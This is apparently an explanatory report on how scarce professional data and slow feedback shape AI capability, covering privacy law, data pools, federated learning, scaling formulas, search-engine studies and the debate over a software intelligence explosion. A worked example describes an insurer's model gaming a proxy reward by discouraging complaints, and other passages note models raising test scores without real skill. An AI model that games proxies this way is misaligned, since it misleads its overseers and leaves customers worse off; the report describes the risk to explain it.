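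The insurer also has to trust the AI company not to reuse its data. The insurer could plant a few invented claims and check whether the public model reproduces them, but this would detect reuse only if the model had memorised the details. Running the training inside the insurer's own systems would be safer. Forethought adds that employees may resist training their replacements and that managers may want to keep running their own business. It expects competition to weaken this resistance once one firm in an industry has adopted AI.

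### Health privacy and data protection

In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA covers hospitals, doctors, health insurers and the suppliers that handle patient data for them. They can use records for treatment, payment and their own operations, but generally need the patient's authorisation to give identifiable records to an AI company for its own products. If they remove the identifying details, HIPAA no longer applies to the records.

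One way to de-identify health records under HIPAA is to remove 18 kinds of identifiers, including all parts of a date except the year. This makes the data much less useful. If a patient leaves hospital on 3 March and returns on 20 March, the cleaned record shows two stays in the same year but not that the second began within 30 days of the first ending. The alternative is to have an expert certify that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, which can preserve the intervals between events but costs more. HIPAA usually doesn't protect a blood test that a patient pastes into an ordinary chatbot, because the chatbot's owner isn't one of the organisations the law covers.

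The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data in every sector. A company needs a legal basis for each use and can't freely repurpose data it collected for something else. Health data needs an additional justification, such as explicit consent or qualifying research. In December 2024, Europe's data protection authorities accepted that AI developers could sometimes rely on their "legitimate interest" instead of consent, if the data is necessary for the training and people's rights do not outweigh that interest. They also warned that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, since someone may be able to extract personal details from it.

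Contracts between businesses reflect the same law. When a company uses Claude for Work, the customer is the "controller", which decides how the data may be used, and Anthropic is the "processor", which handles it on the customer's behalf. A processor that trained its general models on the data without the customer's instructions would be using it for its own purposes, so it would take on a controller's legal duties and probably breach its contract.

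Forethought doubts that these laws are a strong barrier, because companies already send sensitive data to cloud providers under standard contracts, training can take place inside a company's own systems, and AI will get better at removing protected details. A cloud provider that stores a patient's record, though, doesn't normally build it into a product for other customers. Training inside the company's systems avoids sending the data elsewhere, but the resulting model may still contain personal details. Forethought does expect real delays in heavily regulated industries.

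### Laws that open access

The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people and firms rights over the readings their connected products generate. A farmer can ask the maker of her harvester for its sensor readings and have them sent to another company. That company can't use the readings to build a competing harvester, and firms the EU has designated as digital gatekeepers, such as Google's parent Alphabet, can't receive them this way. Since September 2026, manufacturers have also had to design new products so that users can access the data directly, where this is relevant and technically feasible.

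For industrial AI, the law could open up some of the torque, pressure and temperature readings that equipment makers used to keep to themselves. But it doesn't cover conclusions the manufacturer has drawn from those readings through further analysis. It also doesn't cover office records such as an insurer's claim files, because they aren't generated by a connected product.

The European Health Data Space will go further for medicine by requiring hospitals and other holders to make many kinds of health data available for approved purposes, including research and the training and testing of AI systems. Applicants will need a permit from a national body and will work on the data in a secure system from which they can remove only anonymous results. People will be able to opt out, and companies won't be allowed to use the data for advertising or to set insurance premiums. The regulation entered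 into force in March 2025, but most of these rules don't apply until March 2029, and some types of data, such as genetic data, won't be covered until 2031. As of December 2026, developers therefore have to rely on national systems, such as Finland's permit authority Findata.

### Public data programmes

Governments can also publish or organise their own data. The World Bank recommends this because private firms can't capture all the benefits of data that others reuse.

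China has the broadest programme. Its "Data Elements ×" plan, which runs from 2024 to the end of 2026, promotes the use of data in 12 fields, including manufacturing, farming, transport and healthcare. Local governments have set up data exchanges. Since January 2024, Chinese companies have also been able to record some data as an asset in their accounts. They generally value it at what it cost them, so the accounts don't show what a buyer would pay.

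The UK government is setting up a National Data Library to make public-sector data easier to use. In April 2025, the government and the Wellcome Trust, a charitable foundation, also committed up to £600 million to create a Health Data Research Service. Researchers would apply to this single service instead of negotiating separately with many parts of the health system.

The US has focused on science. A pilot of the National AI Research Resource has given researchers computing power and datasets since January 2024. In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which directs the Department of Energy to build a platform for training scientific AI models on federal research data.

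These programmes offer plenty of measurements, scans and statistics, but relatively few step-by-step records of people at work. Governments employ millions of people who handle permits, benefits and inspections. Records of that work would be closer to the data AI companies lack, but they also contain a lot of personal data.

### Trusts, pools and secure rooms

In a data trust, trustees decide who may use a collection on behalf of the people or firms the data came from. Ten insurers could appoint trustees who allow fraud detection but refuse requests to use the data for setting prices. The trustees can negotiate better terms than a single policyholder could. But each insurer gives up its veto over individual uses, and trustees who have to consult everyone may take months to approve a project.

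A sector pool puts members' records in one collection, often on condition that only contributors can use it. Cosmos, Epic's collection of patient records, works roughly this way. A pool preserves model accuracy well because a model can learn from all the records together, although members may code the same event differently. Rivals that pool data also have to be careful about competition law, since a shared database of current prices could help them avoid competing.

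A secure computing room keeps the records in a locked system. At OpenSAFELY, a British service for research on patient records, researchers write their programs using made-up data. The service runs these programs on the real records and checks the results before releasing them, so the researchers never see a patient's record. Statistical studies lose little accuracy this way, but AI training is awkward because a developer can't read the individual failures and the room may have few of the chips needed to train a large model.

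Keeping data in a secure system also does not mean that the people who supplied it agreed to how it is used. In 2025, researchers were training Foresight, a model that predicts medical events, on de-identified records of about 57 million people inside a secure system run by NHS England. The records stayed in that system, but the patients' family doctors had not agreed to this use. NHS England paused the work after doctors' representatives objected that the family doctors had supplied the data for research on Covid-19.

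### Federated learning step by step

Federated learning sends a model to each data holder and trains it there. Researchers at Google set out the standard method in 2017. For example, three insurers with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 claims could use it to train a shared model that decides when to send a surveyor.

1. The insurers agree on the same fields and the same definition of success, such as no reopened claim within six months.
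2. A coordinator sends each insurer an identical copy of the model.
3. Each insurer trains its copy on its own claims, inside its own systems.
4. Each insurer returns the new weights but no claims.
5. The coordinator averages the weights, sends the result back, and repeats the process, perhaps 100 times.

The average gives more influence to insurers with more claims:

w = Σ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

Here wₖ is the value of a weight after training at insurer k, nₖ is the number of claims there, and n is the total. If a weight starts at 0.50 and insurers with 60%, 30% and 10% of the claims return 0.60, 0.50 and 0.20, the new value is 0.6 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.53. The weight rises even though training at the smallest insurer lowered it sharply. If that insurer specialises in old houses, the shared model may make poor decisions about them. Training on all the claims together would usually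 handle such differences better, because a single model would learn from both old houses and new flats, instead of being an average of versions that had diverged in separate training.

Federated learning can still produce a better model than one institution could train alone. In a 2021 study led by Ittai Dayan, 20 institutions trained a shared model to predict how much oxygen patients with Covid-19 symptoms would need. Its average AUROC was 16% higher than that of models trained at single sites. The comparison does not measure how much better a model trained on centrally pooled data would have been.

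Keeping the claims with each insurer does not guarantee privacy, because the returned weights can reveal information about the underlying records. The insurers can hide their individual contributions by adding random numbers that cancel out in the total. If the first adds 7 to its figure and the second subtracts 7, the coordinator can't read either figure but still gets the right total. To protect people's privacy in the finished model as well, the insurers can limit the influence of each claim and add noise that does not cancel. This lowers accuracy, especially for rare cases such as fraud, which have few examples to outweigh the noise.

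The AI company gives up control too. It can't look at a strange claim to check whether the label is wrong, and it has to send its model to every insurer. A model with 8 billion weights stored at two bytes each is 16 gigabytes, so 100 rounds would mean sending 1.6 terabytes to each insurer and receiving as much back. Training only a small add-on to the model would greatly reduce these transfers, but a company with a leading model may refuse to let its weights leave its own computers at all.

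| Arrangement | Cost in accuracy | Cost in control |
|---|---|---|
| Data trust | Little, if trustees allow access to full records | Firms accept the trustees' decisions |
| Sector pool | Little, apart from inconsistent records | Rivals benefit from each other's data |
| Secure room | Some, if chips are scarce and developers can't inspect failures | Developers work under the operator's rules |
| Federated learning | More when firms' cases differ or they add noise | Developers can't see the data and must send out the model |

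### Buying the data or becoming the user

An AI company can avoid much of this negotiation by buying a business that already has the data. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, did this when it bought Cursor. It can now use new Cursor sessions to improve the editor and its general models, as far as its terms with users allow.

The sale alone did not give SpaceX wider rights to older sessions. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission has long held that a buyer must honour the privacy promises a company made when it collected its data. It told Facebook so in 2014, when Facebook was buying WhatsApp. Sessions that programmers ran in Cursor's Privacy Mode, which excludes their code from training, should therefore remain off limits unless those users agree to a change. For later sessions, SpaceX can offer new terms, and programmers who don't accept them can stop using Cursor.

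Reed thinks AI companies may go further and take over whole lines of business, one at a time. An AI company that ran its own insurer could decide what to log, see which claims customers reopened, and let its model make decisions without having to persuade another insurer to try it. But it would also have to pay for the model's mistakes, get an insurance licence, and follow privacy law, and it would learn from only one insurer's customers. Other insurers would have a stronger reason to withhold their data, because their AI supplier would now be a competitor. Courts can sometimes force companies to share data, as when a US judge ordered Google in 2025 to share some search data with rivals.

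### Questions that no longer reach public forums

Some data that used to be public is becoming private because people ask chatbots instead of each other. On Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions, anyone can see each question, its answers, the votes, and which answer the asker accepted. AI companies have trained on this material for years.

In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared activity on Stack Overflow with activity on Russian and Chinese programming forums, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and on mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to the other forums. The comparison matters because Stack Overflow may have been losing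 users anyway. If its activity had fallen from 100 to 70 while activity on the other forums fell from 100 to 93 (invented figures), the relative decline would be 1 − 70/93, or about 25%.

The decline affected experienced users as well as beginners, and votes on new posts suggested no clear change in quality, so ChatGPT had not just removed easy or repeated questions. Gordon Burtch, Dokyun Lee and Zhichen Chen also found a decline on Stack Overflow in 2024, but not in programmers' communities on Reddit, perhaps because people go there for company as well as answers.

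Many questions that programmers would once have posted on forums are now in the logs of coding assistants, which usually hold more detail than a forum post. But only the assistant's owner can train on those logs, and only if the user's plan and settings allow it. When a new programming tool comes out, the first people to get stuck may now ask a chatbot for help, and rival developers, universities and programmers searching the web won't be able to find their solutions.

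## How data volume and feedback speed affect capability

How much a company gains from data its rivals can't use depends on how much each extra record improves a model and how soon the developer learns whether the model's actions worked. In most systems researchers have measured, each extra record helps less as the data grows.

### The standard relation

Researchers usually describe the effect of more data with the formula

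error = E + B / D^β

D is the amount of data. E is the error that no amount of data removes, for instance because the records lack a fact that decides the outcome. The second term, B / D^β, is the error that more data can remove. Researchers estimate the constants B and β by training models on different amounts of data.

To halve the removable error, a developer has to multiply the data by 2^(1/β), which is about 10 when β = 0.3 and 1,024 when β = 0.1.

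Suppose the insurance team trains a model on its 12,000 claims from one year, and the model gets 25% of new claims wrong, including 5 percentage points of error that more data can't remove. At β = 0.3, the team needs about 120,000 claims to cut the total error rate to 15%, and 1.2 million to cut it to 10%. Reaching 15% takes ten years of the team's own claims, or one year if ten similar insurers pool theirs. At β = 0.1, reaching 15% would take about 12 million claims, or a thousand years of the team's own claims.

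Estimates for language models span this range. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind put β at about 0.28 in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Researchers at Epoch AI later reanalysed the same experiments and got about 0.37. Halving the removable error takes 12 times the data by the first estimate and 6.5 times by the second. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, gave 0.095, but its formula had no E, so its figure is not directly comparable with the other two. All three estimates are for predicting text, which is different from succeeding at a job.

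The formula assumes that new records are new examples, drawn from the same mix of cases the model will face. Ten copies of the same 12,000 claims are not as useful as 120,000 different claims. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text up to four times worked almost as well as training on new text, but that the benefit of further repeats fell towards zero. New records can also repeat old cases. Another 100,000 claims for broken windscreens improve a model only slightly on windscreen claims and hardly at all on water damage claims.

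A few hundred claims of a kind the model has never seen may reduce its errors on that kind far more than the formula predicts. A developer can also lower E by recording more about each job. If the customer's description on the phone often shows whether a claim is genuine, recording the calls could help more than collecting ten times as many claims without them.

### Rare cases and the number of copies

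A model that does more jobs encounters rare cases sooner, just as a larger fleet of cars does. The table shows how long it takes to encounter a case that occurs in one of every 100,000 jobs.

| | 1,000 jobs a day | 1,000,000 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|
| Average frequency | Once in 100 days | Ten times a day |
| Time for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once | 300 days | 7 hours |
| Average time to collect 50 examples | Almost 14 years | 5 days |

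Most kinds of work include many rare cases, some much rarer than others. Suppose cases that each occur about once in 100,000 jobs together make up 1% of jobs, those that each occur once in a million make up 0.5%, those that each occur once in ten million make up 0.25%, and so on (invented figures). A model that fails at every case it has not encountered starts with a 2% failure rate. Data from enough jobs to cover the first group reduces this to 1%, and data from ten times as many jobs reduces it to 0.5%. The failure rate halves with each tenfold increase in data, which is the standard formula with β ≈ 0.3. If the rarer groups were larger, the gains would shrink more slowly.

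In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, expects similar diminishing returns if agents learn on the job and combine their lessons in one shared model. He thinks the first 1,000 agents working as consultants would each learn a great deal and the next 1,000 less. He doubts that the millionth would see anything very important that the other 999,999 had missed, and he would not be surprised if the gains followed a power law in the number of agents, as in the formula above.

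His expectation is plausible for the number of new lessons per copy, but each lesson is more valuable when more copies use it. Fixing a case that comes up once in 100,000 jobs prevents about four failures a year at 1,000 jobs a day, and 3,650 at a million jobs a day. A company with many copies also finds the case sooner.

The cost of a failure also varies between jobs. If an ordinary mistake costs $100 and happens in 1% of jobs, it costs an average of $1 per job. A mistake that costs $1 million and happens in one of every 100,000 jobs adds $10 per job. Consulting may have few mistakes this rare and expensive, but driving and medicine have some. In those fields, the millionth copy could be worth deploying for what it learns, even if it barely raises the average success rate.

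### Slow outcomes

The time it takes for outcomes to appear limits how many successive updates a model can receive in a year, if each update learns from the results of the previous one. A five-hour cycle like the one Cursor uses for Composer allows at most 8,760 / 5 = 1,752 updates a year. If the outcome takes 90 days to appear, as with repayment of a 90-day loan, the limit is about four. Deploying a thousand times as many copies produces a thousand times as much data in each cycle but doesn't increase the number of cycles.

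Extra data per cycle can replace some cycles, up to a point. Sam McCandlish, Jared Kaplan and colleagues studied this trade-off in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018). To reach a given level of performance, the number of updates S and the total number of examples N roughly satisfy

(S / Sₘᵢₙ − 1) · (N / Nₘᵢₙ − 1) = 1

Sₘᵢₙ is the number of updates a model would need with unlimited data in each one, and Nₘᵢₙ is the smallest total number of examples that could be enough. Suppose Sₘᵢₙ is 100 and Nₘᵢₙ is one million. The model then needs 200 updates with two million examples and 110 with 11 million, and no amount of data reduces this below 100. Those 110 updates take 23 days at five hours each, or 27 years at 90 days each.

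Real developers would not wait that long, because they can take many training steps on one batch of outcomes, although only the first step is fully on-policy. A few rounds can also improve results a lot. For example, Physical Intelligence's box-folding robots doubled their output after two rounds. Outcomes in old records are already known, so an insurer with ten years of settled claims can train on them immediately. The delay matters most when the model starts doing something that the old records don't contain.

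An insurer could also release a new version of its model every day, using the outcomes that have just arrived from decisions made 90 days earlier. But each update would correct a version that is 90 days out of date. If Monday's update introduces a mistake, nobody sees the result for 90 days, and every version released in the meantime may repeat it.

### Early proxies for late outcomes

Developers can shorten the wait by rewarding a model for an early sign that usually precedes a good outcome. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and colleagues developed a method for choosing such signs in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). They use past records to predict the late outcome from several early measurements, then use the prediction in place of the outcome. When they tested this on a job-training programme in California, employment in the first year and a half was enough to estimate the programme's effect on employment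 over nine years.

The method works if an action affects the late outcome only through what the early measurements capture. Otherwise, a treatment can improve the early measurements and still increase deaths, as happened in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of death, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed them. The trial gave two of these drugs or a placebo to patients who had all had fewer irregular heartbeats on the drugs beforehand. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo.

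Training a model on a proxy adds the risk of reward hacking. Suppose 10% of the insurer's customers call to complain within a week of payment. Of these, 55% later reopen their claims, compared with 5% of the rest, so 10% of claims are reopened overall. The insurer rewards its model for avoiding early complaints. The model learns to end its letters with a discouraging paragraph about how long complaints take, and early complaints fall to 4%. Using the old reopening rates, the insurer predicts that 7% of claims will now be reopened (0.04 × 55% + 0.96 × 5%), but customers are no happier, and the true figure is still 10%. The insurer finds out six months later, when it compares the prediction with the reopened claims.

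Comparing a proxy with the late outcomes is the main protection against relying on one that has stopped working. An insurer that keeps collecting those outcomes can re-estimate the relationship and drop the proxy, but only after making six months of decisions with a faulty model. A proxy therefore speeds up learning about the mistakes it can detect, but nobody can check the proxy itself until the late outcomes arrive.

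### User data and search quality

Economists have studied the value of data most closely in web search, where each click records which result a user preferred. *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine. One night in April 2020, Cliqz ran 5,000 searches using the same algorithm but fewer click records, at various levels from 90% to 0.1% of the full set. People who did not know where the results came from then rated a sample of them on a seven-point scale.

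Cliqz's results for popular searches stopped improving once it used about 20% of its data. Its results for rare searches were much worse, but were still improving when it used all its data. Users made each rare search about once a week, and together these searches accounted for 74% of the traffic. Cliqz matched Google on popular searches but did much worse on rare ones. Google's own results were only slightly worse for rare searches than for popular ones.

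The way Klein and colleagues reduced the data may exaggerate the effect on rare searches. They multiplied each click count by the percentage of data they were keeping and rounded down, so a result with a single recorded click lost it as soon as they removed 10% of the data. A random cut would have left nine in ten of those clicks. But the experiment may also understate the effect of having less data, because they kept the algorithm's settings from the full data, and a real search engine with less data would probably have had worse settings. The experiment couldn't show whether more data would have brought Cliqz up to Google's level.

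Lei, Chen and Sen worked with a smaller search engine in China that relied partly on the market leader's data (*Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities*). When they removed that data for a random group of users, clicks on the engine's search suggestions fell by 4.6%. Unlike Cliqz, this engine could adjust its algorithm to the loss.

Schäfer and Sapi (2023), in *Complementarities in learning from data*, used Yahoo! records and found that the search engine learned more efficiently from many people's searches when it had more data on each person. Two companies with a million records each may therefore have datasets of different value if one has a hundred records on each of 10,000 people and the other has one record on each of a million.

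### Would Google's data help Bing?

*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) covers a much larger engine than Cliqz. For a year, the researchers followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Microsoft's Bing and measured how often users clicked the top result. Click rates can also change as interest in a news story fades, so they counted only the changes that came from a change in the top result. Each doubling of earlier searches for a term raised the click rate by roughly half a percentage point. They estimate that access to Google's data would raise Bing's overall click rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

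Allcott and colleagues call this part of their work more speculative than the rest, because it needs strong assumptions and extends results for new search terms to popular ones. Their results are still close to earlier ones. They calculate that going from one search to 5,000 would add 6.1 points to the click rate, compared with the 3 to 5 points Schäfer and Sapi found in Yahoo! searches.

According to the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) in the antitrust case against Google, Google trains one of its ranking systems on 13 months of users' searches and clicks, which Bing would need over 17 years to collect. Google therefore collects this data about 16 times as fast. At that ratio, the formula in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* would put Bing's click rate at about 26%, still a modest improvement.

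A witness from DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, said that Google's data could speed up DuckDuckGo's work on rare searches by years. The judge agreed that the data would help competitors, and ordered Google to share some of it partly for that reason. But privacy protections may remove much of the data that competitors need. A company can protect individuals by releasing only searches that many people have made, but this excludes the rare ones. The US District Court for the District of Columbia heard that Google's privacy filters removed 99% of distinct searches from the data it shares under a European law.

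Klein and colleagues, who studied Cliqz, consider data sharing necessary for competition, but Allcott and colleagues, who studied Bing, expect it to have little effect. Their findings are more compatible than these conclusions suggest. Cliqz had so little data that its results for rare searches were poor, while Bing already has so much that doubling it would add little. A newcomer can therefore gain far more from shared data than an established company in second place.

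Better methods can also replace data. One of Google's newer ranking models, RankEmbed, trained on a hundredth of the data that earlier ranking models used and produced better results. It was particularly good at rare searches, because it could recognise relevant pages that lacked the user's exact words. In terms of the formula, Google had lowered B or raised β. But RankEmbed still trained on Google's own searches and human ratings, so a rival with the same method would need some data of that kind.

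### Amazon's forecasts and Chinese facial recognition

In *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (2019), Patrick Bajari, Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues separated the effects of two kinds of data growth on Amazon's forecasts of product demand. As Amazon collected more weeks of sales for a product, its forecasts for that product improved, with diminishing returns. In theory, the part of the error that depends on the number of weeks should fall with the square root of that number, so four times as many weeks would halve it.

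A longer sales history for a product helped Amazon predict demand for that product, but adding more products to its category mostly made no difference. Amazon's forecasts also improved over time independently of the amount of data, and the researchers attribute this improvement to better models and technology.

Data from one use helped with another in a study of Chinese facial recognition companies. Police departments in China hire these companies and often give them access to surveillance video. In *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (2023), Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared firms by whether their contracts came from places with many or few surveillance cameras. Both groups had won government contracts, so the comparison largely removes the effect of a contract's money and prestige.

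After winning their contracts, the firms with access to more video produced substantially more new commercial software than the others. The researchers think this is because a firm can use the same data, or an algorithm trained on it, for both police work and commercial products such as shop security. They counted programs, which doesn't show how accurate each one was. The result also concerns one narrow skill, recognizing faces, which look much the same in police video and in a shop. Data may be less reusable across work such as insurance claims and court filings, which have little in common.

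### When data gives a lasting lead

Economists often treat data as a by-product of sales. A company sells more, collects more data, improves its product, and sells more again. Whether this loop gives a company a lasting lead depends on how much data each round adds compared with the one before. Suppose 10% more data makes a product 1% better, and a 1% better product attracts 2% more customers, who supply 2% more data (all invented figures). Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, so a 10% head start in data levels off at 10 / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5%. If the same improvement attracted 12% more customers, each round would add more than the last, and the company's lead would keep growing until something else limited it.

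Google's data would improve Bing's results only slightly, and users responded little to the quality of results. When Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants in an experiment, Bing's share of users fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance. In their simulation, sharing Google's data with Bing left Google's market share at 88.9%. They found that habit and lack of experience with Bing did more to protect Google's share. A third of the people who were paid to switch to Bing for two weeks chose to keep it afterwards.

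In *A Model of the Data Economy* (2021), Maryam Farboodi and Laura Veldkamp model why a large stock of data loses value as it ages. Firms use the data to predict something that keeps changing, such as customers' tastes. In an example from the US court's opinion, people who search for "us open" probably want golf in June and tennis in September.

In a simplified version of the model, a firm measures its stock of data by its precision Ω, which is 1 divided by the average squared error of its predictions. If the world changes by a random amount with variance σ² each year, the precision that survives into the next year is

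1 / (1/Ω + σ²)

At σ² = 0.01, a firm with a data stock of 10 keeps 9.1 (91%) after a year, while a firm with a stock of 1,000 keeps 91 (9%). However much data a firm collects, it can keep no more than 100. A rival that starts late therefore doesn't have to match everything the leader has ever collected.

Farboodi and Veldkamp still expect a newcomer to struggle at first. Its product is poor because it has little data, so it sells little and collects little more. It may have to sell at a loss to get data, as when a company offers a free service. Once it has a reasonable amount of data, each sale helps it improve quickly, though the returns later diminish. In their model, data that only improves predictions can't produce growth forever, because a prediction can't be better than perfect, but data that leads to new inventions could.

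In *Data-Enabled Learning, Network Effects, and Competitive Advantage* (2023), Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright distinguish between learning across users and learning from one user. When a company learns across users, each customer's data improves the product for everyone. The company's lead over a rival lasts while more data still noticeably improves the product, and shrinks as those improvements level off and the rival catches up. Learning from one user makes the product better for that person. An assistant that has learned how one lawyer drafts contracts is worth more to her than an otherwise equally good assistant from another company. This advantage can last after learning across users has levelled off, but it doesn't help the company win a lawyer who has never used either product.

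Customers' expectations also matter in their model. If customers believe that everyone else will choose a company, they may choose it too, even if a rival's product is better today, because they expect the company's product to improve faster.

A 2021 model by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller, which Klein and colleagues summarise, describes a different mechanism, in which user data makes innovation cheaper. If a small company invents something, the leader can copy it at lower cost and regain its position. Investors foresee this and don't fund the small company, so the leader can also put less effort into innovation. The leader stays ahead because nobody challenges it, even though a challenger might have had better technology.

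### What carries over to general-purpose models

The delay arithmetic applies to any system that learns from the results of its own actions. Diminishing returns also appear in language models and in robots trained on human video. But the exact numbers from search don't apply to other tasks. A click on the top search result doesn't show whether a model could complete a week of accounting work, and the rate of improvement on one task is a poor guide to the rate on another.

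The comparison with search also overstates how much a general-purpose model needs to have seen each rare case before. Part of Google's system works like a table of which results people clicked for each search, so it helps little with a search nobody has made before. A general-purpose model can often handle a new case by combining skills from other work. It might correctly handle a water leak on a houseboat, for example, because it has read about boats and about insurance. The waiting times in the table above therefore matter most for cases that depend on facts the model can't work out, such as an undocumented fault in a particular boiler.

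It is harder to tell from these studies whether learning transfers between jobs. At Amazon, data on one product rarely helped with others, but in China, police video helped with commercial software. General-purpose models have gained a lot from mixing many kinds of text, so the Amazon result probably understates how much they can transfer. In the Chinese case, both uses involved recognising faces, so the result doesn't show that records of one profession would improve a model's work in another.

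There is also little evidence so far that user data gives one AI company a lasting lead. Google told the court that it had considered pretraining its Gemini models on its search data but decided the benefit was not worth the cost. It does use some search data in later training for AI-written summaries of search results. In 2025, the court found no proof that Google's lead in search made its AI products better than its competitors'. Patel observes that earlier advantages, such as user engagement with chatbots, did little to reduce competition. He suggests that departing staff, rumours and reverse engineering spread improvements between companies.

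Those observations mostly concern search logs and chat, which contain few complete records of professional work with known outcomes. A company that collected such records for insurance claims might gain more from them, particularly if its rivals had none. What its model learned about each customer's files and habits could also make it harder for customers to switch, even if every company's general model were equally good. Hagiu and Wright's distinction matters here because a competitor can buy or imitate general skill at handling claims, but it can't easily get five years of corrections from one insurer's staff.

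## Whether scarce feedback slows AI progress as a whole

An AI company without insurers' records may take years to build a model that handles claims well. That delay would hardly matter for AI progress as a whole if AI could take over AI research, become a much better learner, and then learn claims handling and most other jobs from a little data. Some forecasters expect roughly this. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Reed quotes, AI far surpasses the best people at every mental task within a year of coding being fully automated. The dispute is over whether an AI company could build such AI mostly inside its own data centres or would first have to deploy its models across the economy.

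### Reed's argument

Reed argues that automating AI research would not quickly produce superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best people at almost everything. He expects superintelligence to come eventually, but only as fast as companies deploy AI. His argument has five steps.

1. Most skills have to be practised.
2. For most skills, AI companies have no data that would let a model practise.
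3. Better sample efficiency doesn't help where the data does not exist.
4. Simulations and artificial data can't fill the gap.
5. Capability in most fields outside coding therefore has to wait for deployment, or for AI companies to rebuild parts of the economy themselves.

Reed argues that skill needs practice, citing how uneven models' abilities are. Models have outscored Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without coming close to being able to practise law, and have lost at tic-tac-toe. He would expect fewer such gaps if all of a model's abilities rose with one general intelligence. Pretraining is a problem for Reed's view, because larger models used to gain many abilities at once that nobody had trained them for. Reed replies that developers now have to work on each ability separately, and that he has seen no convincing evidence that RL generalises as widely as pretraining did.

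Reed illustrates how much data is missing by asking how far models would have got at coding if the internet had never existed. He guesses that, even with today's researchers and computing power, progress would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Twenty billion hours is about ten million years of full-time work. Reed thinks developers are in this position today for most jobs, since no public archive shows step by step how people close a funding round or negotiate with a militia.

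Reed argues that simulation can't help because automated researchers in a data centre could not tell whether a new method had made the next model better at running restaurants. They could see only its score on a restaurant test, and a model can raise its score without getting better at the work. He calls the result a "Goodhart Singularity", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when people aim for it.

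Reed's other reason, which he considers more speculative, is that some facts don't exist until a market produces them. An insurer can't look up whether customers would pay an extra $5 a month for same-day payouts, and the customers themselves may not know until they see the offer. A simulation would only return its programmers' assumptions. He takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek and notes that Ludwig von Mises had it earlier.

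The market argument applies to less of the economy than Reed's conclusion does. It fits pricing, election campaigns and negotiations, where success depends on how other people respond. But the policy and the damage determine what an insurer owes for a burst pipe, so no market is needed to find the amount. A developer still needs records to train a model for such work, but it could buy them or build a decent simulation. For these jobs, Reed has to rely on his claim that tests are poor substitutes for results. That claim is most convincing where results come late.

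### Work that changes as AI spreads

Reed credits Herbie Bradley with the further point that the tasks in an economy may shift as firms adopt AI. Suppose an insurer uses a model to handle the simplest 80% of claims. Its staff then spend their time on disputes and on checking the model's decisions, while fraudsters learn which false claims the model approves. Records from before the change contain some disputes, but no examples of staff checking a model or of fraud designed to get past one.

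If Bradley is right, developers have to keep collecting data as jobs change. They could follow the changes closely where results come quickly. Cursor, for example, retrains Composer on new sessions within hours. But if results take two years, the job may have changed again before the first ones arrive.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also stress deployment, drawing on research into how technologies spread. *AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes new methods, such as language models, from the products that use them, and early use from the later adaptation of working life. Their work makes two separate claims. The first is that AI changes the economy only as fast as firms can build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. They repeated this claim in May 2026, and a guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, extends their emphasis on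 deployment to AI that improves itself. All of this could be true even if capability advanced quickly in the laboratory. The second claim is that much of the learning has to happen inside real organisations, and only this claim implies slower progress in AI itself.

*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 discussion between Narayanan and Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the funder Open Philanthropy, took up the claim about learning. Narayanan argued that developers have to wait for failures to happen in real use, and that the public may not want to take part while developers fix the faults. He added that the harm an error does matters as much as the supply of data. A bad research report wastes its reader's time, but an agent that buys the wrong flight wastes money, so people will tolerate far more practice from a tool that writes reports. He also doubted that "running a successful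 company" is a fixed skill, because success means having an edge over rivals, and rivals can use the same AI.

Some failures are hard to imagine in advance. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes Waymo cars that crowded into a parking lot and honked at one another in the middle of the night. A simulation could easily include this, but only after somebody had thought of it.

### Forethought's reply

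Forethought agrees that today's models would need a huge amount of data to learn every job, but it expects AI to become a far better learner before anyone tries to teach it all of them. In its account, companies first scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research. AI then rapidly improves AI software inside a data centre, with roughly the same number of chips. Forethought calls this a software intelligence explosion. The resulting systems learn thousands of particular jobs only after that.

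The explosion starts roughly when a company's AI systems alone would make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Forethought guesses that the AI systems and researchers together would then provide ten times the original research labour. If about half of research progress depends on labour and the rest on computing power, software progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.5 ≈ 3. Forethought estimates that AI progress overall would be about twice as fast.

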